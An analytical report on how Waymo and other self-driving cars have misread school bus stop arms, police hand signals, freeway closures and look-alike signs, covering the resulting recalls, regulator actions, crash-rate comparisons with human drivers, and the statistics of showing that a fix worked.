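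For most of this episode, the robotaxi drove better than the people around it. It stopped when they did not, and it sent a question to a person instead of guessing. The need for a question was odd, because strobing lights and two extended arms in clear daylight are about as plain as this signal gets. NTSB's account gives the question but not the software's confidence level, so it may have been a routine check. Moving off after the answer arrived is harder to excuse, because the arms were still out. A driver with good judgement whose passenger said "that's not a school bus" would weigh that advice against what was in plain view by looking again before moving off.

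The November fix could hardly have prevented this. It corrected how the software behaved when the car was in a bus's way, but this car appears to have moved because somebody wrongly told it that no active school bus was there. Two days later the district reported another Waymo that had passed a bus on a special-needs route. On 19 January one drove past a bus while children were waiting to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents.

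### NHTSA asks whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to check whether the recall had solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts that at nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

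Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A recall query is a set of questions, not yet a finding, and both sides' statements could be true. In that case, most of the later incidents either happened between mid-November and March or never led to a citation. Schools are also closed for the summer, which is a good part of the period Waymo is counting.

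NHTSA has kept its totals confidential, and the public figures don't fit well with its statement that most of the incidents came after the fix. By January, Austin's school district had published 19 violations from before the fix was finished and five from the two months after. If NHTSA's count includes all 19, there must have been at least 20 incidents after the fix to make a majority. But NHTSA's summary lists only eight Austin citations, so it may be counting in some other way.

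Waymo's cars could have passed more stopped school buses since the fix than before it, even if they now pass a much smaller share of the ones they meet. Waymo finished the fix about nine weeks after the wide release of the faulty software, and the period since then is up to fifty weeks long. Its total mileage also roughly doubled between July 2025 and 2026.

The number of times a Waymo has met a stopped school bus is missing. NHTSA asked for it, vehicle by vehicle, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In the same letter, it asked what criteria the software or a remote assistant may use to decide to go ahead despite a stopped bus. It also asked for an explanation of the software's decisions in each incident, with extra views of the data wherever the video alone did not make them clear.

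### A regression, a wrong ranking or a lack of understanding

Waymo's account describes a regression, a common software problem in which a new release breaks something that used to work. If the regression explained all the violations, Waymo's cars should have passed hardly any stopped school buses before September or after 17 November. The later violations count against that explanation, but the evidence from the earlier period is less clear. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025, three months before the faulty release, although all nine may have come later in the year. Claims Journal gives six for Atlanta. Austin had 19 violations, but Waymo tied only 12 citations to the fault, so either the other seven had a different cause or Waymo's list was incomplete.

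Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks the regression explanation is uncomfortable for Waymo even if it is true. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks why, if the fault was old, Waymo either did not know about it or did not act before the publicity. If the fault was new, as Waymo's recall report indicates, then Waymo built its safety record over many millions of miles with different software, and that record did not predict how the new version would respond to a school bus.

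Another possibility is that the August release only exposed an existing design mistake. In that case, the software would never have firmly ranked obeying a stop arm above courtesy, which did no harm while it seldom detected that the car was in anyone's way. This is probably the best explanation of the autumn incidents, because it accounts for why an old feature became dangerous overnight and why a fix reached the first cars within a week of the decision to release it. Waymo describes the fix as a change of priority. If the recalled software included the separate checker that Waymo has described, the checker did not reject these paths.

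A correct ranking would not have been enough on 12 January. The school bus rule applies only once the software has identified a school bus with active signals, and the answer from Michigan ruled that out. The same problem arises with the officer at the junction.

The autumn mistake is a fair example of what people mean when they say such systems lack common sense. A person who knows what a school bus is for would not think they were holding one up while its arm was out. Waymo's software had recognised the signal, since the car stopped for it, but failed to use it to correct a forecast of what the bus would do. That is a narrower failure than not understanding school buses. The fix, as described, forbids the resulting manoeuvre but does not obviously teach the software that a bus with its arm out will stay where it is.

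Koopman expects systems that use end-to-end learning to struggle in rare situations with their own peculiar rules, and a stop sign on a bus is one of his examples. He is careful not to present this as the cause. The explanation would not fit Waymo's system well anyway, because that system keeps a readable layer between the cameras and the steering.

The five human drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street presumably all knew what a school bus was, so passing one doesn't by itself show that a driver failed to recognize it. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all of them by people. The Verge Today (2026) suggests that Waymo's cars picked up dangerous human habits as the company made them more assertive. A model that learns by imitation could certainly learn to pass stopped buses from recordings of people doing it. But the recall report describes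 a car that moved out of misplaced politeness, which is nearly the opposite of an impatient driver squeezing past.

A sceptic about rules and examples would predict something like this sequence of events. Waymo patched one cause in November, and by January its cars were committing the same offence, apparently for another reason. But the errors may have been becoming rarer. Austin's published figures show 19 violations in the 13 weeks to mid-November and five in the next two months, though the numbers are small and the later period included the Christmas holidays. Waymo claims a "material improvement" since the update.

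Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, and most of it from one city. Austin found its violations because all 519 of its buses carry cameras. Atlanta, according to Koopman, relied on somebody happening to see a violation. Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, where the school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, but that would be weak evidence of good behaviour if the district lacks a similar set of cameras. Another company's robotaxis might have no courtesy feature to go wrong, or they might have a worse fault in a city without bus cameras. Even for Waymo, much depends on what NHTSA finds out about the later incidents. Another patch may end them if they share a single cause, but it will be much harder to call the problem a bug if they have a dozen unrelated causes.

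## Case reports: police hand signals, closed lanes and look-alike signs

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA, one concerning junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand and the other concerning closed lanes on freeways (motorways). Neither involves a school bus, so they are a fair test of whether the trouble in Austin was limited to buses.

### An officer briefly out of sight

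The hand-signal recall followed a collision. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Citing NHTSA's notice, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (Jiemian 界面, 2026) says that a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped, and could enter the junction without permission. The recall covers 4,488 cars with software older than a release of 17 September. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that this appears to be Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Waymo had finished the update by 6 November, so the recall itself led to no further changes to the cars.

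In this case, the car seems to have handled much of what looked difficult about the woman in the dark jacket. It detected the officer, interpreted the gesture as an order directed at it, and stopped. Its mistake came later, when it had to keep following the order after it could no longer see the officer.

A red light stays lit for as long as drivers must stop, but an officer holds up a palm for only a second or two before turning to deal with the cross street. The drivers behind her stay where they are, although her arm is down. Her order stands until she gives a new one or stops directing traffic, almost regardless of how long a camera can see her.

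Suppose a 12-metre bus crosses between the car and the officer at 5 metres a second. It hides her for at least 2.4 seconds, so a camera that takes ten images a second records about 24 images without her. Software that judged each image separately would correctly detect a working traffic light and no visible officer, but would wrongly conclude that nobody was directing traffic. If the light was green, the car would go.

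The usual remedy is a tracker, which keeps an estimated position for an object that the sensors have lost. A tracker has to drop lost objects eventually, or it would keep estimating positions for people who left long ago. A two-second limit might be fine for a cyclist behind a van, but it is too short for the officer behind the bus. The software must also store the officer's order and identify what cancels it.

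The better approach is for the car to work out why it can no longer see the officer. If a bus is blocking its view, her order still stands. If it has a clear view of the junction and she isn't there, it can reasonably conclude after a moment that she has gone and obey the light again. Orders to stop should also last longer than orders to go. Waiting too long loses a few seconds, but a driver who was waved through five seconds ago and has seen nothing since should not enter the junction because of that wave.

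Waymo's software may have lost track of the officer, or it may have kept track of her and wrongly judged that she had finished. A longer memory would solve only the first problem. Waymo has said that its fix is meant to improve the response to manual commands, but has not explained how it works. The public accounts also omit the colour of the light.

This case closely resembles the one in NHTSA's school bus recall. Both times the car obeyed at first and then stopped obeying. In the recall it did so because of a supposed duty to make room, whereas in this case the person giving the signal had disappeared.

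In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Mack Hogan adds two cases that the recall may not cover. A person who waves a car through a red light may not be a police officer, or a real officer may divert traffic onto a freeway where the robotaxi is not allowed to drive. An officer's directions override signs and lights, but the limits on where a Level 4 car may operate come from its maker and its permit, so the second case creates a conflict that human drivers don't face in quite the same way.

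### A roadblock made of police cars

In the same month, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a "traffic break", in which California Highway Patrol officers drive slowly across the lanes with their lights flashing so that nobody can overtake. This empties the road ahead, allowing crews to clear debris or deal with a crash.

In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video taken from the front row of the waiting traffic. The Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and a patrol car swerved into the gap. Rivers adds that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. It then returned to the queue. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so the officers improvised.

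Potter dates the roadblock to Friday 6 November, while Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to the following Tuesday, 10 November. The later date fits better with Rivers, who places the roadblock one day after three Waymos entered a construction zone and dates three closed-lane entries to 9 November.

On Interstate 280, the police signalled only through the position and movement of their cars, without hand signals or signs. The Waymo probably detected the cars, since it hesitated and then hit nothing. But a planner that searches for free space may treat a gap beside a patrol car like a gap beside any slow vehicle. The Waymo needed to stay back because people might have been standing on the road further ahead, believing the police had cleared it of traffic. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anyone, given how well these cars avoid obstacles,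 but he agrees that even a small chance is too much.

Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, soon after moving to California. He was confused, but he saw police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. This is one man's recollection, but most drivers who move to the state presumably have a similar first experience. His encounter is a small natural version of the test that separates the two predictions about driving, because it combined familiar parts in a new way.

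Hogan expects robotaxis to learn to handle such situations one at a time, "recall by recall", as people do. His story doesn't quite support the comparison, since he handled the situation correctly the first time.

### Closed ramps and rows of cones

Waymo's problems with closed lanes date back to the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the 3,871 Waymo cars able to drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. Waymo told the agency that the cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It blamed software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or did both.

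One Waymo car drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so there on 19 April. The software had not recognised the signs, so it failed in the early steps, before any question of priority arises. The roadworks were planned, so somebody knew about the closures before the cars arrived. Waymo first responded by restricting freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and reacted to them.

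On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones. This is harder to explain as a failure of perception alone. A row of cones is mostly gaps, and most of the gaps are wide enough for a car, so a driver has to know what the row is for to treat it as a barrier. If the software also detects something to avoid in its own lane, such as a vehicle cutting in, it may select the space beyond the cones as the safest place to go.

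Waymo did not identify the hazards its cars were avoiding. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where several lanes came together.

Correcting this with a rule never to cross a line of cones would also be wrong. A driver who swerves between two cones to escape a skidding lorry has done the right thing, provided that nobody is working on the other side. The right choice depends on how bad the hazard is and what lies beyond the cones. Waymo wrote that the software had prioritised hazards "inappropriately", which allows for cases where prioritising them is right.

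Waymo began installing a software fix on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had it by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably and rank them more appropriately against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This change is modest, but it comes closest to judgement because the car responds in proportion to how likely a construction zone is, instead of waiting for certainty. Beyond the onboard software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants a larger role when a car enters a construction zone anyway.

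All thirteen of these entries happened on three days. Cars of the same generation run much the same software, so those that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, one after another. The thirteen entries may therefore reflect only three or four separate errors of interpretation. Thirteen cars are still more dangerous to road workers than one, but counting entries overstates the amount of evidence about how often the software misunderstands a closure.

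### The entries after the June update

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. According to Rivers, the November recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The last three match the case that worried California most, in which three Waymos drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. However, Potter dates that case to 5 November in another article. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the eleven incidents.

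These entries led to the second recall of 19 November, numbered 26E086, which covers the same 4,488 cars as the hand-signal recall. This recall includes the newer sixth generation of Waymo's system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo had no software remedy ready when it filed, and for now it has disabled freeway driving in the cars.

The June update did not solve the problem, but it may have had some effect. Waymo lists no entries from July through September, then eleven in six weeks. A later software release may have undone part of the fix, much as a release in August 2025 caused the school bus violations. Waymo may also have begun to drive more freeway miles at night, when crews set out most of the cones, or it may have started counting only in October. Waymo has not published the figures that would distinguish these explanations, such as how many closures its cars passed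 correctly each month.

The descriptions of the fault also differ between the two recalls. In June, the cars might enter a construction zone and drive at speed. In November, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Waymo said that a car might "enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane" in unusual circumstances. Continuing is a separate mistake from entering, because it means the car has failed to revise its first reading despite new evidence. A person who strays behind a line of cones normally notices within seconds that there is no other traffic and that the lorries are parked, and looks for a way out.

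A sceptic about rules and examples will see this as a case of engineers fixing known problems while new ones turn up. That reading is right if the October closures differed from those in spring, for instance if the cars now respected cones but misread a lane closed by a lorry with a flashing arrow. If the cars drove between cones again, the patch was just a poor one, which is bad news for Waymo but much weaker evidence about what machines can learn.

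The June patch seems to have been narrow in at least one respect, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway has no cones or workers where the police hold the traffic, so the car may not have used the improved response at the roadblock.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permit in the state, barred driverless Waymos from freeways and called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The order became public on 17 November.

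The DMV's main reason was that the cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman also cited the roadblock and stressed that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but twenty-four listed entries in seven months are hard to describe as isolated. They may still be rare per mile, but the DMV was judging whether the correction had worked, and for that the recurrence matters more than the rate.

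Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Its cars had driven on California's freeways for years before they carried passengers on them in November 2025, but that experience evidently did not prepare the software for the few places where somebody had changed the road overnight.

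Before driverless trips can resume, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other complex conditions. The DMV has set no date. It has also not said publicly what evidence would be enough, which is a problem because Waymo was presumably satisfied with its own tests in June.

### Signs that address nobody

Cars can also make the opposite mistake and obey something that isn't an instruction. The best-known examples are amateur videos of Teslas from 2021. In one, a Tesla follows a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights, and the car's screen shows a stream of lights flying towards it. In another, a Tesla slows for a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard. A third shows the software mistaking a low yellow moon for an amber light. Tesla has since replaced most of the software, so these videos aren't evidence about its present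 cars.

Mistaking the moon for a traffic light is a classification error. The lights on the lorry really are traffic lights, so a detector that reports them is correct. The software's error comes when it matches lights to lanes and fails to conclude that these govern none. The billboard falls between these two cases because it shows an accurate picture of a real sign.

A car can use several cues to recognise such objects. Lidar measures the distance to the billboard, which gives the true size of the printed sign, and shows that the sign is part of a large flat surface. A map shows no junction near the lorry. A system that relies on cameras has to work out the same things from the image, which is possible but harder.

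Turning any of these cues into a fixed rule would cause trouble elsewhere. A rule to ignore any sign that moves would exclude the lorry's sign, but also the stop arm on a school bus and the paddle in a road worker's hand. A rule to ignore any sign that is not on the map would exclude the billboard, along with every temporary sign that closes a ramp. Qualcomm's five-metre test would count a stop sign on the back of a lorry in the next lane as relevant. A sign in use differs from a sign in transit because somebody put it there to direct traffic, and no single visible feature marks that intention.

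None of Waymo's recalls over buses, officers or lanes involved a look-alike sign, but this is only weak evidence that its cars handle such signs well. A car that brakes because it mistakes a billboard for a road sign usually doesn't cause a crash, so nobody reports it.

### Failures by other makers

Other robotaxis have also had trouble with closed roads. In August 2023, a car from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later shut down, drove into roadworks in San Francisco and got stuck in wet concrete.

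The largest inquiry outside Waymo concerns red lights. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a Level 2 feature that a person must supervise. NHTSA had six reports of crashes, four of them causing injuries, in which a Tesla with the feature switched on had entered a junction against a red light. It also had 18 complaints from owners who said their cars did not stop fully at a red light, did not stay stopped, or showed the wrong light colour on the screen.

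A steady red light is among the least ambiguous traffic signals, so these reports concern basic competence more than judgement. A car that displays the wrong colour has misread the light, but one that stops correctly and then sets off on red has probably made a different mistake, perhaps responding to a neighbouring lane's green light or following the traffic beside it. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests something unusual about its layout. NHTSA noted that Tesla had since acted on the problem there.

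Comparing Tesla's record with Waymo's would be unwise, because Tesla's figures include owners' complaints about a supervised product on millions of private cars, while Waymo's come largely from its own monitoring of a few thousand taxis. When a supervised Tesla runs a red light, the driver has also failed to stop it, and nobody knows how many other Teslas started to run one before their drivers braked.

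### Which failures become public

In most of Waymo's cases, the cars seem to have detected the signal, since they stopped for the officer and the school buses and hesitated at the roadblock. They then gave it too little weight or stopped acting on it too soon. Only the Phoenix ramp cases look like a failure to recognise a sign. If this pattern is typical, improving how the cars remember and prioritise signals would help more than improving their cameras.

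But the evidence for this pattern depends heavily on Waymo's own descriptions. In the June filing, Waymo left the cause field blank, so the only explanation is its one-sentence description of the defect. In that sentence, Waymo joined two different faults with "and/or" and did not say which car had which. Waymo also wrote that it had considered "other events", which it did not list.

Crash reports are even more selective. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report Waymo sent to NHTSA about a crash in Atlanta in October 2026. A robotaxi turned into a one-way street, met a pickup truck coming the wrong way, and stopped. The truck's trailer then struck it. Waymo reported the crash because a passenger went to hospital, though the robotaxi apparently did nothing wrong. The published version blacks out the exact date and the street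 names, so outsiders can't check which signs were there.

A robotaxi that drives between two cones without hitting anything produces no crash report of this kind. The public learned of the freeway entries because Waymo and the DMV disclosed them, and of the roadblock because someone at the scene filmed it. Nobody publishes how often a Waymo has waited correctly behind a traffic break, or remained still while a bus blocked its view of the officer who had stopped it.

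## Fleet records and comparison with human drivers

Fleet records cover every mile driven, including those without incidents, and Waymo looks much better in them than in the incident reports. But they measure crashes, and a car can misread an officer's signals or pass a stopped school bus without crashing.

### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to the company's published safety data. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same places would have had 3.77, which makes its rate 82% lower. Its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone is 95% lower than its estimate for human drivers.

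In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimate the human crash rate from police crash reports and official mileage totals for the areas where Waymo operates. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, they give more weight to the places where the robotaxis drive most. They also raise the number of injury crashes, since about 32% of those are never reported to the police.

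The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by motor insurers, has made the fullest independent check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes to NHTSA, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

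Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it means very little.

In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the difference. Most of the rest is presumably geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's cars have 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the IIHS figures and 90% fewer on Waymo's own, so it is much more certain that they have fewer than how many fewer.

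Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo had nobody in it, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this explains about 42% of the apparent gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures somebody. Having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of how well the car drives.

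These rates cover only Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and Waymo's competitors keep their mileage private.

### How a car can crash less and still misread signals

A robotaxi could misread one in ten officers directing traffic and still be very safe by the published statistics, because most miles contain nothing ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that it meets an officer once every 5,000 miles and that one in every hundred misreadings injures someone. A million miles would then bring 200 officers, 20 misreadings and 0.2 injury crashes. Adding those crashes to Waymo's actual rate would give 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, still 77% below the human estimate.

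Much of Waymo's advantage also comes from skills other than reading signals. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions over the same distance, while its cars had 15. When Waymo (2025) reported a similar reduction over an earlier 56.7 million miles, it attributed this mostly to its cars' ability to detect and respond to other vehicles running red lights, which depends on watching every direction at once and braking early. The same skill can keep a robotaxi's own mistakes out of the crash rate, because a car that wrongly enters a junction may still stop in time to avoid a collision.

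Jang's study looks at the kinds of crash rather than their frequency, so it can include companies that hide their mileage, although Waymo still supplies most of the data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. In crashes between vehicles going straight across a junction, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human drivers.

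A stationary car usually isn't blamed for a crash, but it may have stopped where no sensible driver would. The federal reports are unreliable on this point because the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model classify the descriptions, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact show that the automated car did the hitting. The model's classifications apparently reflected the companies' framing, so Jang used the contact points for the rear-end result instead.

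The closed freeway lanes fall outside Waymo's comparison altogether, because it covers surface streets only.

### What researchers filmed

Hesitation and confusion rarely produce a crash report, so researchers have to look for them. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen collected 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from inside self-driving cars. They examined selected sequences in detail and did not count events across the whole collection.

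In one sequence, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family reasonably concludes that it is waiting for them. When they start to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat winds down the window and shouts an apology.

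The car missed the wave, but the bigger mistake was that its software did not account for how people who wanted to cross would read the signal it gave by stopping next to them. *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises the same pattern between vehicles, in which a self-driving car appears to wait for another car and then starts just as that car moves.

The videos cannot show how often this happens, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload, and awkward moments make better videos than uneventful trips. The software is also at least three years old.

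Newer field work, which has similar limits, suggests that the problem has outlasted that software. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes filming self-driving cars in the United States at junctions where all four approaches must give way. Human drivers settle the order within moments by noticing when another car creeps forward or eases off. The self-driving cars stopped and took a very long time to decide. Sometimes they set off at the same time as another car and stopped again, leaving the other driver to guess what they would do next.

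His colleague Hannah Pelikan rode self-driving shuttle buses for long periods and filmed how people around them reacted when they stopped. She argues that traffic has no "time-out mode", because other people interpret a stop whether or not it was intended to mean anything. Stopping is the standard response to an uncertain signal, but it can make the scene more uncertain for everyone else. Human drivers also confuse each other this way at four-way junctions, and neither researcher reports how often it happens with robotaxis or with people.

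### People at the same signals

Many human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, ‘Still Too Many’* reports on a survey in which 101,334 American bus drivers counted the vehicles that illegally passed them on one day of the 2025–26 school year. They counted 56,024, or about one for every two buses. That scales up to more than 38.4 million illegal passes for all bus drivers over a 180-day school year.

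A comparison between people and robotaxis also requires the number of drivers who stopped, which the survey did not record. If a bus puts out its stop arm 40 times a day and two cars meet it each time, people pass illegally in about 1 encounter in 145. If ten cars meet it each time, the rate is about 1 in 720. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University who studies why drivers miss school buses, has called for counts of legal stops for this reason. He would also add cameras, because a bus driver who is watching children can easily miscount cars.

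Comparisons can mislead badly if they ignore how often vehicles encounter the situation being measured. School Transportation News also published a calculation in which one in every 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin had illegally passed a school bus, compared with one in four of the roughly 100 Waymos there. Waymo's rate per vehicle was therefore 65 times as high, but robotaxis spend most of the day on the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, or some 650 miles per car, which is roughly three times the American average. Adjusted for mileage, Waymo's rate is still about 20 times as high. However, the calculation also includes many cars in greater Austin that never meet one of the school district's buses, which makes human drivers look better than they are.

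Travis Pickford, the school district's assistant police chief, makes a different comparison in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. He says about 98% of the people who received a ticket in the first half of the school year did not receive a second, whereas Waymo had received 24 tickets. The 98% is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because if so few vehicles get a ticket at all, hardly anyone would get two by chance, even if the first had taught them nothing. Pickford still has a point about Waymo, because one company controls the software in every car, so a lesson from the first ticket could have reached the whole fleet.

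The evidence on dark traffic lights is mostly anecdotal. Minnesota's driver's manual says to treat a dark light as a stop sign, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?*, but a reader in St Paul wrote in after a storm to report that many drivers went straight through. Some robotaxis made the opposite mistake during San Francisco's blackout by standing still.

People also misunderstand signs that are in perfect condition. When psychologists show drivers a sign and ask what it means, they regularly find that many get the less common symbols wrong. Such tests probably overstate how often drivers make these mistakes on the road, where the junction and traffic around a sign help to explain it.

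### How many clean encounters it takes to prove a fix

Suppose a company changes its software and its cars then meet *n* stopped school buses without passing any. If the chance of failure at each bus is *p*, the chance of a perfect run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest plausible *p*, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce a perfect run 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

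A hundred encounters without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 encounters.

When Waymo announced its school bus recall in December 2025, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopped school buses, Axios reported. Based on the guesses above for the human rate, Waymo would have needed between about 435 and 2,170 clean encounters to show this. The update had been on every car for less than three weeks, and one car had already failed. Waymo may have had enough encounters in its logs, but it has not published them.

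Austin's own counts don't show whether the fix worked either. The drop from 19 violations to five is encouraging, but the later period contained only about five and a half weeks of school, against 13 in the earlier one. If the weekly rate had not changed, chance alone would put five or fewer of the 24 violations in the later period about one time in four.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the encounters are independent and that the software stays the same. A robotaxi that passes the same bus stop every school morning has 180 encounters a year, but they test more or less one situation. A new software release can undo an earlier one's gains, as Waymo's August 2025 release did, so clean encounters before an update are weaker evidence about the new software.

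A large fleet can quickly record enough encounters with common signals. If a robotaxi met an officer directing traffic once every 5,000 miles, 3,000 encounters would take 15 million miles, or under eight weeks at Waymo's pace in autumn 2025. But if an officer, a dark traffic light and a row of cones occurred together only once every 500,000 miles, 3,000 encounters would take 1.5 billion miles, more than five times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. No company can establish good judgement for such rare combinations by counting successes on the road. It would need tests that create the situation deliberately, and some reason to think that a car which handles one combination will handle others.

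Waymo's downloadable files list miles by place, individual crashes and comparisons with the human benchmark, but not how many stopped school buses, officers, dark traffic lights or lane closures its cars met, or how many the cars handled correctly. No other robotaxi company publishes such counts. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the school bus figure, so a government file may contain it.

### Average drivers and careful ones

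Waymo mainly compares its cars with everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate baseline but warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state road-safety offices, says in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

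Waymo's crash record looks almost as good against drivers of the newest cars as against all drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

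Waymo has also simulated an alert driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. As a rough allowance, removing half of all human injury crashes while keeping the mileage the same would lower the human rate to about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. Professional drivers would also be a sensible comparison for a taxi, but Waymo says no public data on their crashes and mileage are good enough.

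British law bases its standard on how people ought to drive. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already apply a similar test to careless driving, and they do not acquit a motorist just because most people drive the same way. The Act also requires a self-driving car to travel legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. It gives no figure for "acceptably low", and a regulator who wanted one would have to ask for encounter counts.

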